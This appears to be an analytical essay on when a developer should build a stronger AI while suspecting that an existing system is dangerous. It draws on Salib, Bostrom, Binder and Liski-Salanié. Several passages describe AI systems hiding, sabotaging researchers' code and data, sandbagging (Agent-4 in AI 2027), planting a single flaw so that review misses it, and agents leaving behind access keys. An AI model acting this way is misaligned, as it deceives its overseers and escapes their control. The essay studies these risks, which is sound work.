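The illustration assumes that the system knows its chances of success, that it will certainly attack at some point, and that failure is equally bad now or later. A real system might misjudge the odds, or respond to a threat by copying itself to more computers and staying quiet. The hazard rate could then fall for a while, which would make a quiet period even less reassuring.

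### The system has successors to fear too

A dangerous system might try to stay ahead of a rival by improving itself. The usual reason for expecting this, given in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is that being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib thinks the incentives are less simple. People worry about building a more capable AI because they don't know how to make it share their aims, and an AI that built or became a more capable system would have the same worry.

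Salib gives two reasons why an AI might not be able to avoid the problem by copying its goal into the new system. One is that the two systems could still compete. If an AI's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips that it makes itself, a successor with the same goal would try to make its own paper clips, and would compete with the original for steel.

The original AI may also have a different goal from the one its developers intended. Salib imagines an AI whose developers rewarded it for making paper clips, but which came to value bending metal. Training a successor on the same rewards might produce one that values casting metal instead, because casting is faster. The developers would get more paper clips, but the successor would be a failure from the first AI's point of view. The first AI couldn't easily copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal would be spread across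 billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

A simpler version of this has happened in experiments. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need, as if collecting keys had become its goal.

Whether an AI improves itself would then depend largely on whether it learns to align a successor before it understands the danger of an unaligned one. If it does, it has no reason to stop. If it understands the danger first, it should pause until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks an AI is much more likely to understand the danger first, since most people can understand it but nobody has solved alignment. He predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs had any influence over it.

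One objection to Salib's argument is that an AI could become more powerful by running faster or on more chips, without changing its goals. Salib replies that building better hardware would be slow and visible, and that a much faster mind might come to want different things. The reply is weaker if the AI can rent or steal existing chips. Another objection is that some AIs might not care whether a successor shared their aims, and those AIs would go ahead and build one. Developers can also improve a model regardless of its preferences. The lack of a slowdown in progress so far is a poor test of Salib's argument, because people still decide when to train new models.

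Even if Salib is right, the consequences for a developer are mixed. A system that improves itself slowly or not at all has less to gain by waiting, so it could be more likely to attack early. If its later chance of success were 0.4 instead of 0.6, for example, it would do better to act now once k was above 0.25.

The system would also have a reason to interfere with the developer's work on a stronger model. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware or produce false results that lead to dead ends. They would fear a more capable AI and expect people to stop running old models once better ones were available. Salib sees such sabotage as partly good news, since it might prevent people from building something that destroys them. But the dangerous system would also sabotage a developer's attempt to build AI to defend against it.

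### Could people bargain with it?

People and a dangerous system might both want to avoid a fight, or to prevent the creation of an even more capable AI that neither could control. Salib and Goldstein use game theory to ask whether the two sides could reach an agreement. *From Conflict to Coexistence* describes their paper as a notable exception in a field with almost no formal work on conflict between people and AGI.

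Their basic game has two players, people and AIs, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack means trying to disable the other side permanently. These are the payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

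Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein next consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, which works in one version of the game. In that version, people make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 from fighting. People keep 3,500.

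The result is fragile, however. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from attacking. That would leave them with less than 2,999, but they could get 3,000 by leaving it alone, so no division would satisfy both sides. People also couldn't convince the AI that they would always respect its rights.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. People might then trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange would leave both sides better off, and an attack would end all future exchanges. Suppose peace without trade is worth 3,000 to each side, a successful attack is worth 5,000, and trade adds 500 a year to the value of peace. After five years, peace would be worth 5,500, more than a successful attack. But if either side expected the other to attack, it would still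 do better to attack too, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Fearon's example of two gunslingers suggests an objection. Each would like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. People who expect to meet again usually find it easier to cooperate, because they can punish a betrayal next time, but a dead gunslinger can't punish anyone. Trade could solve this problem only by making each side worth more to the other alive. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful trading partners for a long time, even after AIs become better at every job, because AIs would gain by concentrating on the work they do best.

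Building a stronger AI could undermine such a bargain. Once people had a system that could defeat the dangerous one, they would have less reason to keep their promises, and the dangerous system could foresee this. Salib and Goldstein accept that a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be unenforceable, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

The game also assumes that people know whom they are dealing with. A hidden system would have to reveal itself to make a deal, and people could then attack it. People might make a public offer to any system that came forward. In the earlier illustration, let success be worth 1 to the system and failure 0. With no rival on the way, its best plan is worth 0.6, so it should accept only an offer worth more than that. With k above 0.5, its best plan is worth 0.3, so an offer worth slightly more than 0.3 would be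 enough. A visible rival therefore lets people offer less, but it also makes an early attack more attractive to the system if the bargain fails. If the system thought there was only a 50% chance that people would keep their word, the offer would have to be twice as large.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be a different game and that some of their results depend on the payoffs they chose. They don't claim that legal rights would remove the danger. A developer with a p of 10% would also have to decide whether to give valuable rights to systems that are probably harmless but might use the property they gained to become more dangerous.

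### When the suspect system helps to build its rival

A suspect model may not need to attack or bargain if it is already working on the system meant to replace it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Using ratings made by its own models, Anthropic later estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work.

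A model can affect its successor by writing its code, producing its training data or grading its answers. The influence of training data can be hard for people to see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a strong preference for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student, a small OpenAI model, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards.

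Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a more worrying trait, using a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Students trained on numbers it generated gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. But the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

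Later researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Schrodi and colleagues also found the effect in one of Google's Gemma models, but attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. This explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models in the original experiments because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. If the LoRA explanation is right, a developer that trains a new model from scratch faces little risk from this route.

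The researchers chose the traits and passed on the data in these experiments, so the results are not evidence that a model would try to shape its successor. In July, agents at OpenAI left behind signing keys that gave later agents access to computers. That is closer to a real case, but the keys did not change how any model was trained.

The best-known account of a model deliberately shaping its successor is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. In it, the model Agent-4 does most of the AI research at a company called OpenBrain and is about to design Agent-5. Staff notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, which suggests that it had been holding back. Tests of its internal activity also show signs of deception. None of this is proof, and a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. A committee has to decide whether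 to keep using Agent-4.

The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps Agent-4 running and staff make quick fixes until the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve its own aims, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating freely, catches it lying and shuts it down. The company then goes back to older, weaker models and uses them to build a successor whose reasoning people can read.

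Agent-4 is dangerous in both endings. A real committee would also have to consider that its model might be harmless and that it might lose its lead for nothing by delaying. The story also assumes that Agent-4 can give Agent-5 the aims it wants, which Salib expects to be difficult. But a model that couldn't do this could still do a lot of damage by sabotaging the developer's safety work, because the successor might share neither the developer's aims nor the older model's. The two dangers would then be connected, as in the earlier example of a corrupted new system.

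Reviewing the model's work helps, but how much depends on what the model is trying to do. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of deliberate flaws. If the model plants ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through, but the reviewers will almost certainly find some of the others. A model that wanted to avoid suspicion would plant only one, which has a 5% chance of getting through. Review limits the model in this way only if reviewers recognise that a planted flaw is deliberate. If they mistake it for an ordinary bug and fix it, the model can try again the next day.

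## How much risk is worth taking to end a continuing danger sooner?

A developer can lower the added risk by reviewing its suspect model's work more carefully, but the review takes time, and any existing danger continues in the meantime. The break-even condition compared the two dangers at a single moment, but a developer that can choose when to build also needs to know how each changes over time.

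In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as people stay in a vulnerable situation. If nobody can deflect asteroids, for example, the chance of a disastrous strike is about twice as high over 2,000 years as over 1,000. A step risk comes from the transition out of such a situation, and people take it only once. Hurrying does not necessarily reduce a step risk, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the chance of stepping on a mine.

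A dangerous system that is already running is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the system runs. The added risk from a new system built to stop it is roughly a transition risk, which is taken once, when the new system is introduced. Waiting means more exposure to the existing system, but it gives researchers time to reduce the risk from the new one.

### The best moment to build

Binder published a minimalist model of this choice on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2021, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists among earlier work on the subject. The model has a constant hazard rate, b, from existing dangers. A new system removes those dangers completely if it works, and its added risk, r, falls as safety research advances. The chance of surviving until time t is e^(−bt), so the chance of success from building at that time is:

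e^(−bt) × (1 − r(t))

Let the added risk fall at a rate g, so that r(t) = r0·e^(−gt), where r0 is the risk of building today. Waiting a little longer lowers r at a rate of g × r. It also exposes the developer to the existing danger, which reduces the chance of success at a rate of b × (1 − r). The best moment to build comes when the gain from waiting no longer exceeds the loss, so gr = b(1 − r), which rearranges to:

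r = b / (b + g)

Suppose building the new AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe (r), each year of waiting cuts that chance by a tenth (g), and the existing system has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe (b). Waiting another year then improves the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 2 percentage points because the new AI is safer, and reduces it by about 0.8 points because the existing danger continues, so the developer should wait. If r is 5%, the gain is about 0.5 points and the loss is about 0.95, so the developer should build. The gain and the loss are equal when r is about 9%.

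This table shows the results for a system whose added risk is 20% today and falls at 10% a year. Building it immediately would give an 80% chance of success in every row.

| Existing danger (b) | Added risk at which to build | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% a year | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 5% a year | 33% | None | 80% |

In the model, holding for ever is never the best choice, because a constant hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain, whereas building offers some chance of ending the hazard. With b at 1% a year, the chance of survival is 37% over a century and 0.7% over five centuries. It falls below 1% after about 460 years, so beyond that point even a new system with a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe would give a better chance of survival than never building one.

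The right value of b depends on whose survival the decision-maker cares about. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, while humanity's is 0.1%. It would build at an added risk of 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could do harm in such a case by lowering the new system's risk just enough for the government to accept it.

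Whether a technique for reducing the risk does harm depends on what would happen without it. If the added risk is 12%, the government will wait just under three years for it to fall to 9% and then build anyway. A technique that cut the risk to 8% today would lead the government to build sooner and with less risk, which is better for everyone. The technique would do harm only if the government would have used those three years for something better, such as negotiating an agreement to wait.

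### When the danger may not exist

When a decision-maker only suspects that a dangerous AI system exists, the risk of waiting another year falls with each year that passes without incident, rather than staying constant. This is because each such year lowers the probability that the system exists, as explained earlier.

As an illustration, let the initial existence probability p0 be 30% and the hazard rate λ be 0.2 a year if the system exists. A successful new system removes the danger, and its added risk again falls at a rate g. There is a 70% chance that no dangerous system exists, and a 30% chance that one does, in which case it has not yet caused a catastrophe by time t with probability e^(−0.2t). The chance of survival from building at time t is therefore:

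(0.7 + 0.3e^(−0.2t)) × (1 − r0·e^(−gt))

| When the developer builds | r0 = 20%, g = 0.1 | r0 = 35%, g = 0.1 | r0 = 35%, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| After 3 years | 74% | 64% | 80% |
| After 5 years | 71% | 64% | 79% |
| After 10 years | 69% | 65% | 74% |
| Never | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When the added risk falls slowly, the developer should build now if that risk starts at 20%, but never build if it starts at 35%. A developer that never builds survives if no dangerous system already exists, which has a 70% chance of being true, and building at any time in the second column gives a lower chance of survival. If safety research is much faster, as in the last column, the developer should wait about three and a half years before building.

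A developer that used the rule for a constant hazard could make a serious mistake in the second case. At the start, the chance of a catastrophe is 30% × 0.2, or 6% a year. Putting 6% into b / (b + g) gives a limit of 37.5%, so a system with an added risk of 35% would seem good enough to build immediately. Building now is slightly better than building next year, as the rule implies, but the rule also assumes that the danger will stay at 6% a year, when it drops to about 2.7% after five quiet years and 1.1% after ten.

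The developer would not regret having held off, either. After five quiet years it would put p at 14%, so never building would give an 86% chance of survival from then on, compared with 79% if it built.

How quickly the suspected system would act can matter as much as whether it exists. In the first column, where λ is 0.2 a year, the developer should build today. If λ were 0.01, with everything else the same, it should wait about 21 years, and its chance of survival would rise from 80% to 92%, because a slower danger leaves time to make the new system safer. A developer that has an estimate of p but not of λ therefore cannot tell whether to hurry.

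Even if the suspected system does not exist, other dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases may continue, and a new AI might help prevent them. If the model includes even a small permanent hazard, building eventually becomes better than never building, but the wait could be very long.

### Ordinary death as a state risk

Bostrom's 2026 paper is about a danger that certainly exists. Everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades, unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

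His calculations count only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count people who may be born later. He assumes people have an average of 40 years left to live. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, raising the average remaining life to about 1,400 years, and that a failed one would kill everybody immediately.

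In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and not launching gives 40. Launching is better if x is below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumption that people would live 1,400 more years. If they would live only 60 more years instead of 40, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a limit of 33%. The limit also depends on how much people value distant years. If they value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it, Bostrom's formulas imply that the limit falls from 97% to about 44%.

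People can also wait for safety research. Bostrom's rule for when to launch is close to b / (b + g), with ordinary mortality in place of b. An average of 40 years left to live corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. If safety improves at 10% a year, b / (b + g) gives a limit of 20%, and his exact formula gives about 19%. These are some of his results for the best delay, without discounting:

| Annual reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
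|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. A short wait is enough if it improves very fast, while waiting when it hardly improves at all lets people die for little added safety.

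Bostrom finds that discounting generally lengthens the best delay before launch. If there is no safety progress and the initial risk is 50%, a 3% discount rate changes the advice from launching now to never launching. A better quality of life after launch shortens the delay, because people have more to gain, while an aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens it. When he includes all three factors, the risk at the best time to launch is still about 21% if safety improves by 10% a year and the initial risk is 50% or more. If safety improves by half every year, it is about 4%.

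People of different ages would want different launch dates. If safety improves at 10% a year, then using b / (b + g) as a rough guide, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of about 50%, and someone with 60 years left about 14%. Bostrom notes that old, ill or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date.

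### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the system they are trying to make safe. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess what the real one will be like. Once they have it, they can test it in controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects progress to slow again after they have solved the easier problems.

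In one of his scenarios, a powerful system is ready now but nobody has deployed it. Research reduces its risk at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The best pause before deployment is about four months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

If the system is still five years away, it can be better to speed up development to reach the period of fast safety research sooner. With an initial risk of 20%, and risk falling at 5% a year during those five years, the ideal plan would be to have the system immediately and launch it after a pause of 1.3 years. Nobody could build it that quickly, but the result explains Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then being ready to pause before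 full deployment.

A danger that arises during the pause makes the best pause shorter. Bostrom considers what would happen if the annual death rate doubled to 5%, perhaps because less advanced AI had made weapons more available. The best pause for a system with an initial risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months. A dangerous AI that was certainly running would have a similar effect. If it were uncertain whether the AI existed, the effect would weaken with each month that passed without signs of it, because its existence would become less likely.

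This advice assumes that almost all of the risk arises at deployment, so researchers can safely study a finished system in the laboratory first. The attack on Hugging Face gives good reason to doubt that, since OpenAI's unreleased prototype got onto the internet during a test. If a system is already dangerous once a few staff are using it, developing it quickly brings the transition risk forward, and pausing before release is too late to avoid that risk.

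Bostrom also models safety tests during the pause. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. In the scenario above, if the developer begins with no idea how dangerous the system is, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% and lengthens the average wait by about 14 months. The benefit would be smaller if dangerous systems recognised the tests.

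Bostrom warns that a pause could come too early and leave people less willing to pause when it would help. Development could move to secret projects or less careful countries. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, the first systems built afterwards might be a sudden and dangerous leap in capability. A pause would also prolong people's exposure to harm from existing AI that a more advanced system could have helped prevent. This last concern is the reason a developer who suspects that a dangerous system already exists might want to build. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

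### Whose survival counts?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks Bostrom's caveats are not enough. He is shocked that Bostrom, who did so much to draw attention to human extinction, now writes as if only living people mattered. He calls the statement that other perspectives are left for future work a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions if anyone objects, while policymakers may still act on them.

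Häggström also objects that the calculations measure people's well-being and largely leave out what they want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He further objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be asking too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

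Bostrom considers people who care about their relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this still leaves out anyone who cares about generations not yet born.

Readers made similar criticisms when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum. One argued that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethical view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also pointed out that a surgical patient makes the final decision, and that anyone can analyse the patient's options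 without claiming the right to choose. Another comment predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison without its qualifications, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

Bostrom added that governments usually act as if they care more about their current citizens than about others who might ever live. His critic agreed but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction.

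The critic's distinction can greatly lower the limit on x. Suppose a person values humanity's survival after their own death as much as another 1,400 years of their own life. If humanity is otherwise safe, launching now would be worth (1 − x) × 2,800 years to them, and never launching would be worth 1,440. Their limit on x would fall from 97% to 49%. If they valued humanity's survival as much as 14,000 years of their own life, the limit would be about 9%.

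The disagreement can also be described as one about the value of b. If a person cares only about the people now alive, b includes ordinary deaths and is about 2.5% a year. If a person cares only whether humanity survives, b excludes ordinary deaths, because other people are born, and might be 0.1% a year. With safety improving at 10% a year, the first person should accept a risk of about 20% and the second about 1%. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on the second, impersonal view, very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

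Another objection applies even if only living people matter. According to a footnote in the paper, x could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. As one reader pointed out, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would then count as worthwhile under the simplest model if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, because the average length of life would be 56 years instead of 40. Most people would surely reject that, which suggests that the average leaves out something important about how we should treat people.

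Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this could make a long delay worthwhile. In the scenario with a finished system and an initial risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old before launch. With a lower discount rate, it is about 15 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so the main results assume that only superintelligence could extend lives this much.

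A developer that suspects a dangerous AI already exists should therefore be careful about using Bostrom's figures. He finds high risks acceptable mostly because of deaths from ageing and disease, not because of the danger from existing AI. A developer that wants to justify a new system as a defence should be able to do so based on the hazard from the dangerous system alone. If it also counts the lives that better medicine would save, it is making a different argument, which the people it puts at risk may not accept.

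### Does building end the dangerous period?

These models assume that a successful new system ends the danger for good. Economists have also considered a more gradual way out. *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2020 working paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner that he later developed with Philip Trammell, suggests that people are advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy them, but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Bostrom, summarising the paper, calls this a "time of perils".

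Growth could help because people spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer. Extra consumption adds less and less to their lives, while staying alive remains very valuable. Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth may therefore improve the chance of long-run survival even if it increases the danger in the short run.

Suppose the dangerous period would last 100 years, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18%. If faster growth shortened the period to 50 years but raised the annual risk to 0.3%, the total would be about 14%. If the annual risk rose to 0.4%, the total would again be about 18%, so faster growth would not reduce it.

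Whether speed helps depends largely on whether the dangers are state risks, which grow with the time spent exposed to them, or transition risks, which come from making a change. A society that is exposed to nuclear weapons for half as long has less time in which to use them. But if each new technology brings a fixed risk when people first build it, a society that builds ten technologies takes all ten risks however fast it builds them. Much of the danger from building more capable AI may be transition risk.

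The argument is also about the growth of a whole economy, so it gives limited support to a single developer deciding whether to build a stronger AI. The AI would have to make society richer, and people would then have to spend enough of that money on safety, and spend it well, before a catastrophe occurred. That could take decades, and a dangerous AI already running might cause a catastrophe sooner.

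A new system can bring a state risk of its own. Bostrom mentions a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year that people use it. If a new defensive AI is like that, building it replaces one continuing danger with another. Suppose existing dangers pose a risk of 1% a year, and the new system has a one-off risk of 5% but would reduce the annual risk to 0.2%. Building then gives a better chance of survival than holding only over periods longer than about six years. If the new system's own continuing risk kept the annual total at 0.9%, the period would have to be longer than about 51 years.

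## What is the best policy when a threshold may already have been crossed?

A developer that has just made a large jump in capability has more reason to fear that it has built something dangerous than one that reached the same level ten years ago and stayed there. Each further increase in capability adds to that reason for fear. The models in the previous section omit this effect because they start with a given level of suspicion and only reduce it as years pass without a catastrophe. Liski and Salanié, in a paper forthcoming in *The Review of Economic Studies*, work out the best policy for someone whose past actions may have triggered a catastrophe.

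### Two older approaches

Earlier economists mostly avoided the question by assuming an answer to it.

In the hazard-rate approach, a catastrophe has some chance of occurring each year, and that chance depends only on present conditions, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Two countries with equally polluted lakes face the same risk, even if one polluted its lake over fifty years and the other did so last summer. People can delay the catastrophe or prepare for it. Liski and Salanié point out that the approach amounts to assuming that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe.

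In the unknown-threshold approach, the catastrophe occurs as soon as people cross a limit whose location nobody knows. The economist Kemp studied a version of this problem in 1976, about how to eat a cake of unknown size. If no catastrophe has occurred, people know that the levels they have already tried are safe. Tsur and Zemel showed in 1994 that it may then be best to stay put, because going further could cause a catastrophe and going back would give up benefits without making anyone safer.

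For a developer with a suspect model, p would be 100% under the hazard-rate approach and zero under the unknown-threshold approach. A developer that puts p at 10% can't use either. The certainty in the unknown-threshold approach is also unrealistic for many environmental problems. Liski and Salanié cite climate researchers who argue that delays in the climate's response will hide its true state for decades.

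### How past actions leave a legacy

Liski and Salanié's model adds a delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe, as in their example of the skater on thin ice. A planner can raise or lower a stock, Q, such as the carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people with a disease. If the stock ever goes above a threshold, whose position she can only guess, a catastrophe will eventually follow. Its hazard rate, λ, is constant from then on, so the average delay is 1/λ years. The damage depends on the level of the stock when the catastrophe occurs.

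The legacy of the past, written π, is the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred so far. It plays the same part here as p does for a dangerous AI system. To calculate it, the planner goes through every past step that took the stock to a new record. Each step had some initial probability of crossing the threshold. She multiplies that probability by e^(−λa), where a is the number of years since the step, because a catastrophe triggered long ago would probably have occurred by now. Let J be the sum of these products, and F the initial probability that the threshold was below the highest level so far. Then:

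- The survival probability, meaning the chance of having had no catastrophe by now, is 1 − F + J.
- The legacy is π = J / (1 − F + J).

As an illustration, suppose the stock stands at 40 and the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Let λ be 0.2 a year, for an average delay of five years. In 1,000 such cases, the threshold is below 40 in 400 of them and above 40 in the other 600. How many of the 400 catastrophes are still on their way depends on how the stock got to 40:

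| How the stock reached 40 | Triggered but not yet occurred | Never triggered | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise over the past 20 years | 98 | 600 | 14% |
| Steady rise over the past 2 years | 330 | 600 | 35% |
| Rise over 2 years, then 18 years at 40 | 9 | 600 | 1.5% |

All three planners are at the same level today, and none has seen a catastrophe. The planner who rose quickly and recently has the highest legacy, because there has been little time for a catastrophe to occur. The calculation uses the highest level ever reached, so lowering the stock does not directly reduce the legacy, which falls only as time passes without a catastrophe.

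### Three targets

Liski and Salanié next ask where the planner would want the stock to end up if she had no doubts. The answer depends on four quantities:

- ν(Q) is the net gain from a slightly higher stock, ignoring catastrophes. It falls as the stock rises.
- D(Q) is the damage if the catastrophe occurs when the stock is at Q.
- D′(Q) is how fast that damage grows as the stock rises.
- ρ(Q) is the chance, per unit of increase, that going slightly further will cross the threshold, if it still lies ahead.

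Damage that comes later counts for less, so the planner multiplies it by λ/(λ + δ), where δ is her discount rate. If λ is 0.2 and δ is 0.03, the multiplier is 0.87.

The main worked example is a pandemic. The stock is the logarithm of the number of infected people (in the model's own units), so the quantities above apply to percentage changes in infections. Letting people mix raises production but also infections. Too many infections may trigger a breakdown, after which production drops by 5%, the death rate doubles and the planner can no longer control the disease.

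| Target | What the planner knows | Condition | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| QN | No catastrophe is possible | ν = 0 | 300 |
| QD | Past actions have triggered one | ν = λ/(λ + δ) × D′ | 110 |
| QE | Past actions have not triggered one | ν = λ/(λ + δ) × ρD | 50 |

A planner who is certain that a breakdown is coming aims for 110 infections instead of 300, because fewer people will die if fewer have the disease when it happens. If she is certain that she has not triggered a breakdown, she has more to lose and stops at 50. The delay between triggering a breakdown and its arrival makes her slightly bolder. Without that delay, the paper's figures would give a target of about 42.

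### Where to stop

A planner who doesn't know whether she has triggered a catastrophe has to allow for both possibilities. If she raises the stock and then stops for good, she should stop where:

ν(Q) = λ/(λ + δ) × [(1 − π) × ρ(Q)D(Q) + π × D′(Q)]

The left side is the gain from going slightly further, and the right side is the expected harm. With probability 1 − π, no catastrophe is coming, but going further might trigger one. With probability π, a catastrophe is already coming, and going further makes it worse. The two older approaches are the extreme cases, since setting π to zero gives the condition for QE and setting it to one gives the condition for QD.

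With the paper's pandemic figures and a legacy of 50%, the condition holds at about 73 infections. Increasing infections by 1% from there brings a net gain of about 7.6 in the model's units. If no breakdown is on its way, the expected loss from triggering one is about 10.9. If one is already coming, the extra infections make it worse by about 4.2. These two losses average about 7.6, which equals the gain, so the planner stops. With a legacy of 80%, she would stop at about 92 infections.

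She has to weigh the harms at each level of the stock rather than average the targets, because the harms don't change in proportion to the stock. At a legacy of 50%, the right place to stop is 73, whereas averaging 50 and 110 would give 80.

### When it may be too late to help

In the example above, a higher legacy leads the planner to accept more infections. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, and their first theorem shows that it is the best policy if QE is below QD and the stock has not yet reached QE.

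To tell which target is lower, the planner can compare the chance that one more step triggers a catastrophe with the percentage by which that step would worsen one already on its way. If the step has a 3% chance of triggering a catastrophe but would make a pending one only 1% worse, the risk of triggering one is her main reason for caution, and learning that she has already triggered one would remove it. Strictly, she should make this comparison at QD.

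Under the first theorem, the stock never falls. The planner in the pandemic example starts at 32 infections and lets them rise as fast as possible until the stopping condition holds, somewhere between 50 and 110. Her legacy grows during the rise because each new record adds more to it than the passing time takes away. She then holds infections at that level. If nothing happens, she becomes increasingly confident that she triggered nothing, but she has no reason to raise infections further because she is already above QE. Nor does she have reason to lower them, since the levels she has tried now seem safe and she is still below QN.

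In a version of the model about carbon emissions, the planner doesn't know how much carbon people can emit in total before they trigger a catastrophe. If cutting emissions does little to limit the damage, her best policy depends on the legacy of past emissions. When that legacy is below a critical level, she emits as fast as possible for a time and then stops. When it is above that level, she becomes fatalistic and never stops, which guarantees the catastrophe she feared she had already triggered.

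Liski and Salanié acknowledge that this policy is not prudent. It follows from valuing production highly compared with lives. It is also awkward for anyone who wants to hold people to account, because the planner with the highest legacy is the one who recently moved fastest, and having moved fast becomes a reason to keep moving fast.

### Retreating first and returning later

The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which QD is below QE because the damage depends strongly on the level of the stock. In that case, a planner who thinks a catastrophe may be coming has good reason to cut back before it arrives.

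Suppose one more tonne of emissions is worth $1 but would add $1.60 to the discounted damage from a catastrophe already on its way. Cutting a tonne costs $1 and saves an expected $1.60 × π, so the planner should cut back if π is above 62.5%. If π is lower and the stock is already above QE, she should leave the stock where it is, because raising it might trigger a new catastrophe.

The retreat is temporary. While the stock is low, the planner sets no new records, so each quiet year lowers the legacy. Eventually the chance that a catastrophe is coming is too small to justify the sacrifice, and she lets the stock rise again. She can do this without triggering anything new until she gets back to her old record. She stops there if that record was above QE, and otherwise continues to QE. The legacy affects how far and for how long she retreats, but not the final level of the stock.

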